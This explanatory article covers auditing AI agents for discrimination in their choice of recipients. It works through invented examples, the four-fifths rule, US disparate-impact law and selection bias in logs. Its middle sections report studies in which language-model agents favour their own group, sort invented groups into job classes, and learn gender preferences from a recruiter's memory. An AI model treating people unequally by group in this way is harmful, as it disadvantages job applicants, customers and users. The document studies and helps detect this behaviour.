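# Auditing AI agents for discrimination in whom they act on

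## What does it mean to discriminate through the choice of recipient?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or messages over many steps, with little human direction. A recruiting agent, for example, might search a database of jobseekers, write to some of them, follow up with those who do not answer and forward a few names to a hiring manager. The recipient of an action is the person, organisation or other agent it affects. An agent discriminates through the choice of recipient when members of one group are more likely than members of another to receive its help, or to suffer its harm, for no good reason. This can happen even when each action looks proper on its own.

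Auditors of such systems work mainly from the agent log, the stored record of what the agent saw, what it did and, in some systems, the reasoning it wrote. The quickest way to summarise a log is to count actions by type, such as invitations and reminders. Each type's share of the total makes up the action mix, which doesn't show who received what. To account for recipients, an auditor needs to know which group each one belongs to and who was in the candidate pool, meaning everyone the agent could have acted on when it chose. The log may well not list the candidate pool.

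Protected groups matter most in law. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) lists separate statutes for credit, housing and disability. The arithmetic is the same for any grouping, including groups of software agents.

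### Entry, selection and pairing

An agent recruiting for a job has to find a suitable candidate, then decide whether to write to her, and then decide what to write. Her group can count against her at each step.

An agent can contact only the people in its candidate pool. Suppose a city has 1,000 suitable people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and the agent searches for a job title that people in group B seldom use. The search returns 500 people from A and 100 from B. The agent then writes to a fifth of each group, which is 100 people from A and 20 from B. It treated the groups identically within the pool, but a suitable person from A had a 10% chance of being contacted, compared with 2% for a suitable person from B.

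An auditor who starts from the pool will miss this, but one who starts from the whole city has to defend that choice. American courts have argued for decades over which population to use as the comparison. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) give the example of women firefighters who serve Brooklyn, who could be compared with the women of Brooklyn or with the women of all New York City. Some claims have failed because the claimants chose too broad a population.

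Selection is choosing whom in the pool to act on. Pairing is deciding which action each selected person receives, so that one person gets a warm invitation and another a form letter. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, found bias at the pairing stage among simulated agents.

### Two invented examples

In the first invented example, the candidate pool has 500 people from each group, and the agent sends 200 messages, some invitations to apply and some follow-ups.

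| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Messages sent | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| of which invitations | 98 | 42 | 140 |
| of which follow-ups | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 28% | 12% | 20% |

The wording of the messages is identical for both groups, and so is the split: 70% invitations, 30% follow-ups. Someone who read all 200 messages would find nothing to object to. Now imagine an agent that writes to 100 people from each group with the same 70/30 split. It also sends 140 invitations and 60 follow-ups, so its action mix matches the first agent's exactly. (That 140 is also the number of messages to group A is a coincidence.)

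The two agents differ in their selection rates, the share of each group's members in the pool whom the agent acted on. The first agent messaged 140 of the 500 members of group A (28%) and 60 of the 500 members of group B (12%), so a member of group A was more than twice as likely to get a message. The selection ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.43.

In the second invented example, the agent contacts 100 people from each group. The pools are the same size, so the selection rates match, but the agent treats the groups unequally in what it sends them.

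| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Invitations | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Form notices | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A fair agent that sent each group 50 invitations and 50 form notices would produce the same total column. Even an auditor who had the candidate pool and compared selection rates would see no difference between the groups, because the agent contacted both equally.

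### Why the totals hide both gaps

The first example has a gap in the chance of selection:

P(selected | A) − P(selected | B) = 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.16

The upright bar means "given", so P(selected | A) is the probability that the agent selects someone, given that the person is in the pool and belongs to group A. The second example has a gap in the chance of a given action once selected:

P(invitation | A, selected) − P(invitation | B, selected) = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

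The action mix contains neither quantity. A log of actions covers only selected people, so the share of invitations in it, P(invitation), is an average over the two groups, weighted by how many of the recipients came from each:

P(invitation) = P(A | selected) × P(invitation | A, selected) + P(B | selected) × P(invitation | B, selected)

For the first example, that gives 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.70. The two weights always add up to one, so they don't affect the result when both groups get invitations at the same rate. The agent could have sent 199 of its 200 messages to group A and the mix of invitations and form notices would barely change. In the second example, the sum is 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.50. Any two rates that average one half give the same result, so an agent that invited everyone it contacted in group A and no one in group B would still show an even mix.

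Multiplying the two stages together gives the chance that a person in the pool ends up with a given action:

P(invitation | group) = P(selected | group) × P(invitation | group, selected)

In the first example, this figure is 19.6% for group A and 8.4% for group B. It is useful because people want invitations, but gaps at the two stages can cancel out in it. Suppose an agent writes to 200 of the 500 people in group A and invites 30% of those it writes to, while it writes to 100 of the 500 in group B and invites 60%. Both groups receive 60 invitations, but group A also receives 140 form notices and group B receives 40. Whether that difference is wrong depends on how a form notice affects the person who gets it.

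### The four-fifths rule

The best-known test of whether a gap between groups' selection rates is large enough to worry about is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines on hiring procedures that American agencies adopted in 1978. Under the text of the rule from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the federal body that enforces job discrimination law, enforcers generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", and generally do not regard a rate above that line as such evidence. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) describes the test as a "rule of thumb" for when an employer may be at risk.

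The first invented agent's ratio of 0.43 is far below the threshold. It could have stayed above the threshold by sending 111 of its 200 messages to people in group A and 89 to people in group B. The second invented agent also falls short when the right rate is used, which is the share of each group's recipients who got an invitation. That share was 40% for group B and 60% for group A, a ratio of 0.67.

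The rule has exceptions that matter for agents. Under the EEOC text, a smaller difference can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if special recruiting has made the pool unusual. If the first example had only 25 people per group, with 7 messages to A and 3 to B, the rates would still be 28% and 12%. But a standard test, which divides the gap by its expected random error, gives 1.4 for this small pool and 6.3 for the original one. The usual threshold is 1.96, so chance could easily explain the gap in the small pool but is an unlikely explanation for the gap in the original.

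Watkins and colleagues point out that the ratio changes if one counts the unfavourable outcome instead of the favourable one. If an agent reports 2% of group A's customers to a fraud team and 4% of group B's, then 98% and 96% are left alone, and the ratio of 0.98 passes comfortably even though group B's customers are reported at twice the rate. For harmful actions, an auditor should therefore measure the share of each group who were harmed as well as the share who were not.

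An audit's result also depends on how much activity goes into one calculation. Under the guidelines' "bottom line" provision, enforcers usually leave the separate steps of a hiring process alone if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. This approach suits agents poorly, because gaps at different stages can cancel out. Pooling across jobs can also mislead. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4 million applications that passed through pymetrics, a company whose models recommend or reject applicants based on how they play a set of online games. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.62% of the individual positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to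 such positions.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Machine-learning papers often call the selection ratio the "disparate impact ratio", as *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) does. Watkins and colleagues object to the name, with good reason. In law, disparate impact is a conclusion a court reaches after hearing both sides, and a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the ratio.

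American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of their group. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disqualified black applicants at a higher rate. The employer lost even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination.

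Either kind could produce the message counts in the first invented example, 140 and 60. If the agent reads first names and prefers those typical of group A, that is disparate treatment. If it instead prefers people who logged in to the jobs site during office hours, and group B works more night shifts, the rule is neutral on its face but may have a disparate impact.

Lawyers have mostly brought claims about automated systems under disparate impact, because intent is hard to ascribe to software. Cen and colleagues note that this may be changing, because some lawyers and scholars have begun to consider disparate treatment claims about "reasoning" models that seem to state an intent. Such claims would make the written reasoning in an agent's log important evidence, though that reasoning may not be what drove the agent's choice.

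A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps. First, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that answer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The selection ratio can satisfy only part of the first step, because the claimant must also connect the gap to a specific practice.

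The federal government has recently tried to narrow the doctrine. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion issued in June, concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects alone and push employers to make decisions based on race. It interpreted disparate-impact liability as covering only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Rescission would remove the agency's four-fifths text but not Title VII, which private claimants and state agencies can still enforce. Some states and cities, by contrast, are requiring bias audits of automated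 hiring tools. The four-fifths ratio remains a convenient measure for auditors even if the guidelines are rescinded.

### When a gap has an innocent explanation

A gap in selection rates may reflect a difference between the groups that the agent was right to consider. In the earlier example with 500 people from each group, the job might be in nursing and require a licence, which 280 people in group A and 120 in group B hold. If the agent writes to half the licence holders in each group, it sends 140 messages to group A and 60 to group B. The selection ratio over the whole pool is still 0.43, but it is 1.0 among people who could lawfully do the job.

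In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court considered an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other staff were white. The Court held that this imbalance was not enough by itself to make a case of discrimination, since it could have had what an earlier opinion called a "myriad of innocent causes", and that claimants had to identify the practice responsible.

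A factor can shrink the gap without justifying it, though. A nursing licence is an easy case because the job requires one. If the agent had filtered on a degree from one of ten named universities, the same calculation would make the gap disappear, but the auditor would still have to ask whether the degree predicts anything about the work. Adjusting for a factor assumes that the agent was entitled to use it, and the auditor cannot establish that by calculation from the log.

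Equal selection rates can mislead in the same way. If groups A and B are the same size in the pool, and 200 people in A and 400 in B hold the licence, an agent that writes to 100 licence holders from each group has a selection ratio of 1.0 over the pool. But it has written to half of the qualified people in group A and a quarter of those in group B.

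## What is the evidence that AI agents do this?

Researchers have found in several simulations that AI agents treat recipients unequally depending on their group. In the most detailed simulation, by Lee, agents met at random and could choose only how to treat each other. Agents chose their recipients in a few other studies, but most of these did not isolate the effect of the recipient's group.

### Twenty agents with meaningless labels

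Lee put 20 agents in a simulated social world, all running on the same language model. Each agent had a short personality description, such as "diplomatic and fair". Ten had the group label Kappa and ten had the label Tilon, both invented. On every turn, one agent met another at random and chose one of six actions: compliment, cooperate, offer an alliance, respond neutrally, gossip or criticise. A run lasted 500 turns.

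Each agent also had a trust score for every other agent, which ran from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. The score rose by 0.15 after a compliment and by 0.20 after cooperation, fell by 0.15 after criticism, and stayed the same after a neutral response. The agents saw their scores on every turn, so earlier treatment could affect later choices.

Lee used six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and ran each set-up 20 times with different random seeds. Agents treated the two groups alike when the prompt hid the other agent's label. This result is more a check on the simulation than a finding about the models, because an agent can't favour its own group without knowing who belongs to it. When the prompt showed both agents' labels, all six models favoured their own group.

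| Model | Difference in treatment, own group minus other group (percentage points) | Trust gap after 500 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | cooperate +15.8, compliment +14.6, neutral −30.1 | +0.100 |
| Falcon | alliance offer +3.8, neutral −13.8 | +0.046 |
| Mistral | neutral −13.7 | +0.038 |
| Llama | compliment +11.9, neutral −11.5 | +0.033 |
| Gemma | neutral −12.0 | +0.033 |
| OLMo | cooperate +6.3 | +0.014 |

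The trust gap is an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other group. Almost none of the unequal treatment was hostile. In two consecutive turns of one run, a Qwen3 agent in the Kappa group met a Tilon and then another Kappa, and its trust in each was 0.50. It greeted the Tilon politely, which counted as neutral, and complimented the Kappa.

A third condition kept the labels visible but let each agent cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. The simulation turned any further attempt into a neutral response. Lee gives the full breakdown of actions for this condition. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of meetings in which an agent took that action, first among meetings with its own group and then among meetings with the other group.

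| Model | Compliment | Cooperate | Alliance offer | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 39.6 / 30.1 | 21.6 / 14.6 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 38.8 / 55.1 |
| Falcon | 25.4 / 24.9 | 6.7 / 2.4 | 10.4 / 1.7 | 57.5 / 71.0 |
| Gemma | 76.0 / 64.7 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 23.9 / 35.3 |
| Mistral | 91.5 / 86.6 | 3.1 / 1.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.5 / 11.6 |
| Llama | 96.2 / 90.9 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.7 / 9.0 |
| OLMo | 0.0 / 0.0 | 22.9 / 22.4 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 76.8 / 77.2 |

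The paper reports gaps of 5 to 16 percentage points in its abstract but 6 to 30 in its body. The two tables explain this inconsistency. The higher range fits the condition without rationing, and the lower range fits the rationed condition if one leaves out OLMo, which barely distinguished between the groups there.

Rationing did not significantly widen the trust gap in any model, and in Llama the gap fell from 0.033 to 0.009. Under some theories of human conflict, scarcity would be expected to make groups more hostile to each other.

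Lee also tested whether the agents needed constant reminders of group labels to show favouritism. The second condition mentioned the labels up to 21 times per turn, because the list of trust scores included them. Cutting this to two mentions, one for each agent in the meeting, reduced the trust gap to between 34% (Llama) and 80% (Mistral) of its original size. In another set of runs, Lee told the agents outright that sticking together could give their group an advantage, and the trust gap shrank in four of the six models. Three of those four, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, now complimented almost everyone they met, which left little room to treat anyone worse.

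### How small differences add up

For Qwen3, a meeting between agents in the same group raised trust by an average of 0.054 more than a meeting between agents in different groups. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so each pair meets about 2.6 times in 500 turns. A friendly action raises both agents' trust, so every meeting counts for both, and the expected trust gap is 2.6 × 0.054, or about 0.14. The actual gap was 0.100, probably because trust could not rise above 1.

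The gap was still growing when the runs ended, so its eventual size is unknown. That isn't surprising, since each pair met fewer than three times. Lee's rule of thumb is that each percentage point of difference in treatment adds 0.012 to the trust gap, but this seems too high. By that rule, Llama's 11.9-point compliment gap would produce a trust gap of 0.14, about four times the actual one.

The size of the trust gap depends on the scoring rules Lee chose, so it doesn't generalize to other systems. The differences in treatment are better evidence about the models themselves.

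### Would an audit of the log have missed it?

Lee describes the discrimination as "invisible to standard action-log audits". This is roughly true of an audit that only counts actions by type. Making the labels visible produced statistically significant changes in the totals in all six models, but no action's share moved by more than 0.6 percentage points in Llama or 1.3 in Gemma. In the other four models, the largest shifts were between 3.4 and 9.8 points. For example, Qwen3 replaced some compliments with cooperation, and Falcon replaced some with neutral responses. No model criticised or gossiped more. An auditor could notice such shifts only by comparing the log with one from agents that could not see the labels.

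Sorting an action log by recipient can reveal discrimination that the overall totals hide. In the rationed condition, about 93% of Llama's actions were compliments, which looks friendly. But agents gave a neutral response to 9.0% of the other group and 3.7% of their own, a ratio of 2.4. Auditors can make this comparison without extra data as long as the log records the groups of both the acting agent and the recipient.

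An audit has to record both the agent's group and the recipient's group. If Kappa agents favour Kappas as much as Tilon agents favour Tilons, and the groups are the same size, each group receives about the same treatment overall, so an auditor who looked only at the recipient's group would miss the bias. The result is less relevant to a company's recruiting agent, which has no obvious group of its own, than to networks where agents represent different firms or teams.

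Reading the agents' stated reasons would have caught part of the problem. Lee repeated the runs and recorded a sentence of reasoning for each action. At most 1.1% of these sentences named a group when the labels were hidden, compared with between 6.9% (Gemma) and 30.5% (Llama) when the labels were visible. One Qwen3 agent justified a neutral response by saying that the two agents came from rival groups, although the prompt had not mentioned any rivalry.

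But an auditor could not judge how biased a model was from how often it mentioned groups. OLMo had the smallest trust gap and named a group in 27.4% of its turns, while Qwen3 had the largest gap and named one in 14.2%. Mistral, Falcon and Gemma mentioned groups more when meeting someone from their own group, and the other three models did so more when meeting someone from the other group. Lee reads the mentions as evidence that the models reasoned deliberately about groups, though the reasons they stated may not be the real ones.

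Because encounters were random, the experiment is good evidence that agents pair actions with recipients unequally, but it doesn't show whom agents would approach if they could choose.

### Dividing points and filling jobs

An AI agent might also see other AI agents as its own group and humans as outsiders. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* with 64 agents in two groups. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients, where giving one recipient more meant giving the other less. When one recipient came from each group, agents tended to favour their own. This bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, but it could return when the agents had reason to doubt this. The experiment therefore shows a bias against humans only when agents are unsure whether they are dealing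 with humans.

Agents can also develop a bias they did not start with. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. In each of 40 rounds, the model chose one of four applicants for a job, each from a different invented group, and then received feedback on whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model was not told this.

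The jobs fell into four classes, with doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors as examples. The researchers measured how far each group ended up in particular classes:

Stratification = 2 − average over groups of H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of a group's jobs in a given class, and the sum runs over the four classes. If a group's jobs are spread evenly across the classes, H is 2 and the group adds nothing to the score. H is 1 if the jobs are split evenly between two classes, and 0 if they are all in one.

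Fair random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 hires are too few for random choices to even out perfectly. Human players scored 0.84. The leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, close to the score for giving each group only one kind of job. Newer and larger models generally did worse than their predecessors. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku.

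The researchers think this happened because the models explored too little. If the first doctor from one group does well, as nine in ten will, a model has little reason to try a doctor from another group. The employer won't notice anything wrong, because 90% of hires succeed whomever the model picks. When the researchers cut the success rate to 10%, most models spread the jobs more evenly. The most reliable remedy they found was to make diversity part of the stated goal.

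The favoured group usually changed from run to run, so an auditor who pooled logs from many deployments could see equal treatment overall even if every deployment treated the groups very differently. Claude Sonnet 4 without step-by-step reasoning was an exception. Its assignments were much more alike across runs, so it may have been responding to the invented names or their order.

### Choosing partners and teams

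When agents can choose their partners, they don't always choose agents similar to themselves. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose one of six other agents to help with a task. They described each candidate's personality in the prompt and stated that all six were identical in capability, tools, speed and cost. In 150 trials, the model chose the conscientious candidate 103 times, the open-minded one 33 times and the neurotic one 14 times. It never chose the extraverted, agreeable or balanced candidates.

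The researchers then gave the choosing agent a personality of its own and ran 225 more trials. It picked partners like itself less often than chance would predict. Lee found the reverse, probably because an agent can use a personality description, unlike "Kappa", to infer something about how a partner will work. For instance, the agent chose the open-minded candidate for every creative task. The choices also show how allowing only one winner can turn a small preference into a large gap in selection rates, since a candidate who always comes a close second has a selection rate of zero.

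For *Once Upon a Team*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) collected the profiles of 1,000 real people from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sorted them into lists of ten, with two people from each of five countries. Three inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek Chat, chose six people from each list and gave each one a task. Each model went through all 100 lists ten times, so the three models made 3,000 team decisions.

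The largest gap was for candidates who gave their pronouns as they/them. Adjusted for features of their biographies, such as experience and programming languages, their estimated odds of selection were 0.03 times those of he/him candidates for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 0.17 times for DeepSeek Chat. At a ratio of 0.03, if a he/him candidate has a 60% chance of selection (odds of 1.5), a similar they/them candidate has a chance of about 4%. She/her candidates were at a significant disadvantage only with GPT-4o-mini, where the odds ratio was 0.79.

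The paper's introduction says that Nigerian candidates were less likely to be selected, but its results table shows the opposite, with their odds of selection between 1.39 and 1.54 times those of Americans in all three models. The results should also be read with caution because the analysis treats ten passes over the same list as independent, which makes the margins of error too narrow, and because real profiles differ in ways that the adjustment may not capture. These problems alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for they/them candidates.

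Names and appearance can have a similar effect when the candidates are also agents. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) simulates workplaces in which an AI boss assigns tasks to other agents. When the agents were identified only by numbers, the links between agents and jobs were nearly uniform. When they had names and physical descriptions, an agent described as a 28-year-old man with glasses scored 0.52 for data scientist, though his description didn't mention qualifications.

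### Recruiting agents that remember

A recruiting agent with a memory can learn a preference from the person it works for. Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2026), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, built an agent that stored summaries of which candidates a simulated recruiter had shortlisted. The agent used these summaries to rewrite the recruiter's search, retrieve 20 candidates and rank them, with GPT-4.1 producing the final order. It always returned a list of 20 names, so the mix of actions it took could not reveal any bias.

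The researchers estimated what share of attention men and women would get from someone reading each list from the top, giving more weight to higher places. In their clearest test, the agent started with ten men and ten women. The final ranking raised men's share of attention from 0.53 to 0.58 for recruiters who had mostly shortlisted men, and lowered it from 0.52 to 0.40 for those who had mostly shortlisted women.

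The differences were larger when the agent used its memory at every stage, with men's share at 0.69 for the first kind of recruiter and 0.21 for the second. Those two figures aren't a fair comparison, because the researchers based each recruiter's history on the gender balance of the profession. Recruiters who had mostly shortlisted men were therefore generally hiring in fields with more men.

More direct evidence comes from the agent's search instructions, 60.5% of which mentioned a gender preference. An auditor could find these mentions with a simple text search. Removing explicit signs of gender from the memory and the biographies nearly stopped the final ranking from shifting attention between men and women, though clues such as the word "actress" remained.

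The researchers also looked for candidates who ranked below someone of the other gender whose biography was less relevant. In the version that made full use of memory, re-ranking made this problem worse in 77% of cases. With explicit signs of gender removed, it still did so in 57% of cases.

### Shopping and negotiating agents

An agent that buys something also chooses a seller. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES, where an agent picked one of eight products on a page. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges to measure how much each affected the agent's choice. Their results show how a neutral-looking preference could produce discrimination, but they are not evidence of discrimination, because the experiment did not vary the seller's group.

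The researchers modelled each choice by giving every product a score, U, that added up the effects of its features. The chance that the agent picks product j is then:

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where the sum runs over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop added 1.06 to a product's score. That multiplies its odds by about 2.9, so a product with a 10% chance of being the agent's choice would rise to 24%. The same badge brought it to 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models also preferred products in the top row and those with more reviews.

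Suppose sellers from one group joined the shop more recently and have half as many reviews as everyone else. By the researchers' estimates for GPT-4.1, a product that would otherwise have a 10% chance of being chosen would drop to about 6%. The agent would have no information about the sellers' group. Whether this counted as disparate impact would depend on whether the number of reviews was a good enough reason for the difference.

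Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove their preference for the top of the page, but a model update could change position preferences by accident. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. An audit of a shopping agent may therefore be out of date as soon as the agent's underlying model changes.

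Unequal results can also come from the people who instruct the agents. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, which then negotiated for them. The agents had no information about the writers' characteristics, but the writers' gender and personality still explained a substantial part of the differences in outcomes, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between humans. An auditor would miss this pattern unless the log recorded who wrote each agent's instructions.

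### Playing a person and treating a person

Other studies vary the identity of the agent instead of the recipient. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) introduced this method, in which a model plays people from different social groups and researchers compare its actions. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) extended it to everyday decisions in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They had GPT-5.4 play 20 invented people from each group and choose between two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse.

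The atlas contains 506 scenarios in which the choices differed significantly by race, gender identity or political ideology. For example, in 20 scenarios that offered a formal and an informal way to communicate, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. The total of 506 is a poor measure of how common such differences are, because the researchers were searching for them. They dropped scenarios that showed little difference in an early trial and let the model rewrite failed ones up to three times.

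When a model plays a Native American woman, its actions show how it predicts such a woman would behave. How it would treat her as a job applicant is a separate question, which researchers can test more directly by changing only the name on an application. Both questions apply to personal assistants, because the user is both the person the agent stands in for and the person affected by its actions. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an AI travel agent that books a flight with two stops because of a stereotype about what its user would be willing to pay.

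### How far this applies to current agents

None of these experiments used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and none examined logs of agents doing real work. The most recent models in any of them were Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, which the atlas tested on 306 of its scenarios, but the atlas did not vary the recipient. The best evidence that a leading model will sort recipients by group comes from the hiring game, which used models from 2025.

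Lee suggests that leading models might show less bias because their developers train them more intensively to behave well. Lee also suggests that models might show more bias between real social groups than between invented ones, such as Kappas and Tilons, because they have learned associations with the real groups. But they could also show less, since developers train models specifically to avoid bias by race and sex and have no reason to do so for invented groups.

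Scores on standard bias tests aren't enough to show whether an AI agent discriminates. Wu and colleagues point out that newer and larger models do better on tests that ask one question at a time, but such models did worse in their hiring game.

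## What must a log record to show who was passed over?

If an agent reads 2,000 profiles and writes to 200 people, most logs will list only those 200. An auditor can't work out a selection rate unless the system also saved all 2,000 profiles. Researchers who run simulations avoid this problem by building the candidate pool themselves.

A missing pool also distorts comparisons between the people who are in the log. It can even make the worse-treated group look better treated.

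### An agent that flags and escalates

Suppose a bank's agent reviews unusual transactions by 1,000 customers in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, 100 cases are serious and 900 are minor. The agent first flags customers, then escalates some of those it flagged to a human investigator. It flags every serious case, along with 100 minor cases in group A and 400 in group B. In both groups, it then escalates half of the serious cases and a tenth of the flagged minor ones.

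| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged: serious cases | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged: minor cases | 100 | 400 |
| Escalated: serious cases | 50 | 50 |
| Escalated: minor cases | 10 | 40 |
| Escalated, as a share of those flagged | 30% | 18% |
| Escalated, as a share of everyone reviewed | 6% | 9% |

A log that includes only flagged customers can make an agent look lenient towards a group it escalates more often. Suppose groups A and B have the same number of customers. The agent flags 200 customers in A and escalates 60 of them to an investigator, and it flags 500 in B and escalates 90. A customer in B is one and a half times as likely to be escalated, but the log shows an escalation rate of 18% for B and 30% for A. B's rate is lower because the agent flags 300 extra minor cases there and then drops most of them.

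Recording how serious each flagged case was would fix part of the error. The auditor would see that the agent escalated 50% of serious flagged cases and 10% of minor ones in both groups, and would rightly conclude that it escalates even-handedly. But the agent treated the groups unequally when it decided whom to flag. The evidence is the minor cases it let go, 800 in group A and 500 in group B, and the auditor can't get these numbers from records of flagged customers, however detailed.

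The same thing happens when the agent offers help. If a recruiting agent writes to anyone competent from group A but only to outstanding people from group B, the people it contacts from group B will be stronger on average. A hiring manager will probably interview a larger share of them, so if the log begins with the message, group B will appear to have an advantage.

### The dispute over police records

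*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) describes this problem in research on police use of force. Researchers had used records of stops to compare how often officers used force against people of different races. But officers see many people they don't stop, and police records contain nothing about them. If officers stop white people only for serious offenses such as assault, but stop minority people for much less, the white people in the records will be more dangerous on average. Officers may then use force against a larger share of them, and the data will seem to show bias against white people.

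Knox and colleagues proved that the usual comparison understates bias against minorities under four assumptions:

- Officers use force only after a stop, and they record it.
- Officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass.
- Stops that officers would make regardless of race are at least as likely to lead to force as stops they would make only of minorities.
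- After adjusting for recorded circumstances such as place and time, officers meet both groups in comparable situations.

They admit that the last assumption is strong. Under all four, the true gap for the minority civilians in the records is:

corrected gap = gap in the records + ρ × rate for white civilians in the records

Here ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the share of recorded minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. The formula also works for the flagging agent. The agent flagged 200 people in group A, so it would have flagged 200 in group B if it had applied the same standard. The other 300 of B's 500 flags give a ρ of 0.6:

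−0.12 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.06

The agent would not have escalated 30 of the 500 flagged customers in group B (6 per cent) if they had been in group A. The log contains every number in this calculation except ρ, and as Knox and colleagues point out, the records are compatible with almost any value of ρ.

For New York, they took ρ from earlier research suggesting that about a third of stops of Black civilians were discriminatory, and applied it to about 5 million police stops from 2003 to 2013. The usual method implied that 10% of the force used against Black and Hispanic civilians would not have happened if those civilians had been white, while the corrected figure was 39%.

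Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, replied that researchers can still measure discrimination in a later decision. Their main example is a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people the police have arrested. The arrests may be biased, but if the prosecutor sees only a case file, researchers with the same files can compare people of different races whose files otherwise match. This works if researchers have nearly everything that affects the prosecutor's decision. The comparison doesn't measure bias in the arrests, and Gaebler and colleagues don't claim it does.

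In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) responded to an earlier draft of this argument. They said the condition would rarely hold for the police. If the records don't distinguish jaywalking from assault, for example, the condition would require officers to be equally violent towards jaywalkers and attackers. With imperfect records, they argued, the method gives the right answer only if the error from missing information happens to cancel out the error from biased selection.

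In the flagging example, an auditor who knows how serious each case was gets the right answer about escalation. Without that information, the auditor will see a bias in favour of group B that doesn't exist.

Gaebler and colleagues' condition should be easier to meet for AI agents than for police officers. An officer's suspicion or mood is never recorded, but a language model's choice depends on its input, weights, settings and some randomness. A log that stores the full input at the moment of escalation therefore contains everything the agent was given about the customer. Gaebler and colleagues concede that later-stage bias is hard to isolate when one person makes both decisions, like an officer who stops someone and then uses force. An agent that flags and escalates also makes both decisions, but anything like suspicion that carries over from the first to the second is usually in text that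 the log can store. The auditor still has to find customers whose inputs are similar enough to compare, and there may be few.

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* that even a correct estimate of the effect of race among people who were stopped can be misleading about everyone the police see. If officers also stop some white people whom they would have ignored had those people been Black, the estimate can point in the opposite direction from the bias in both stops and force.

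The dispute matters less if researchers have data on the people police left alone. Knox and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, researchers could calculate the overall effect with just two more numbers for each set of relevant circumstances: how many minority civilians and how many white civilians the officers encountered.

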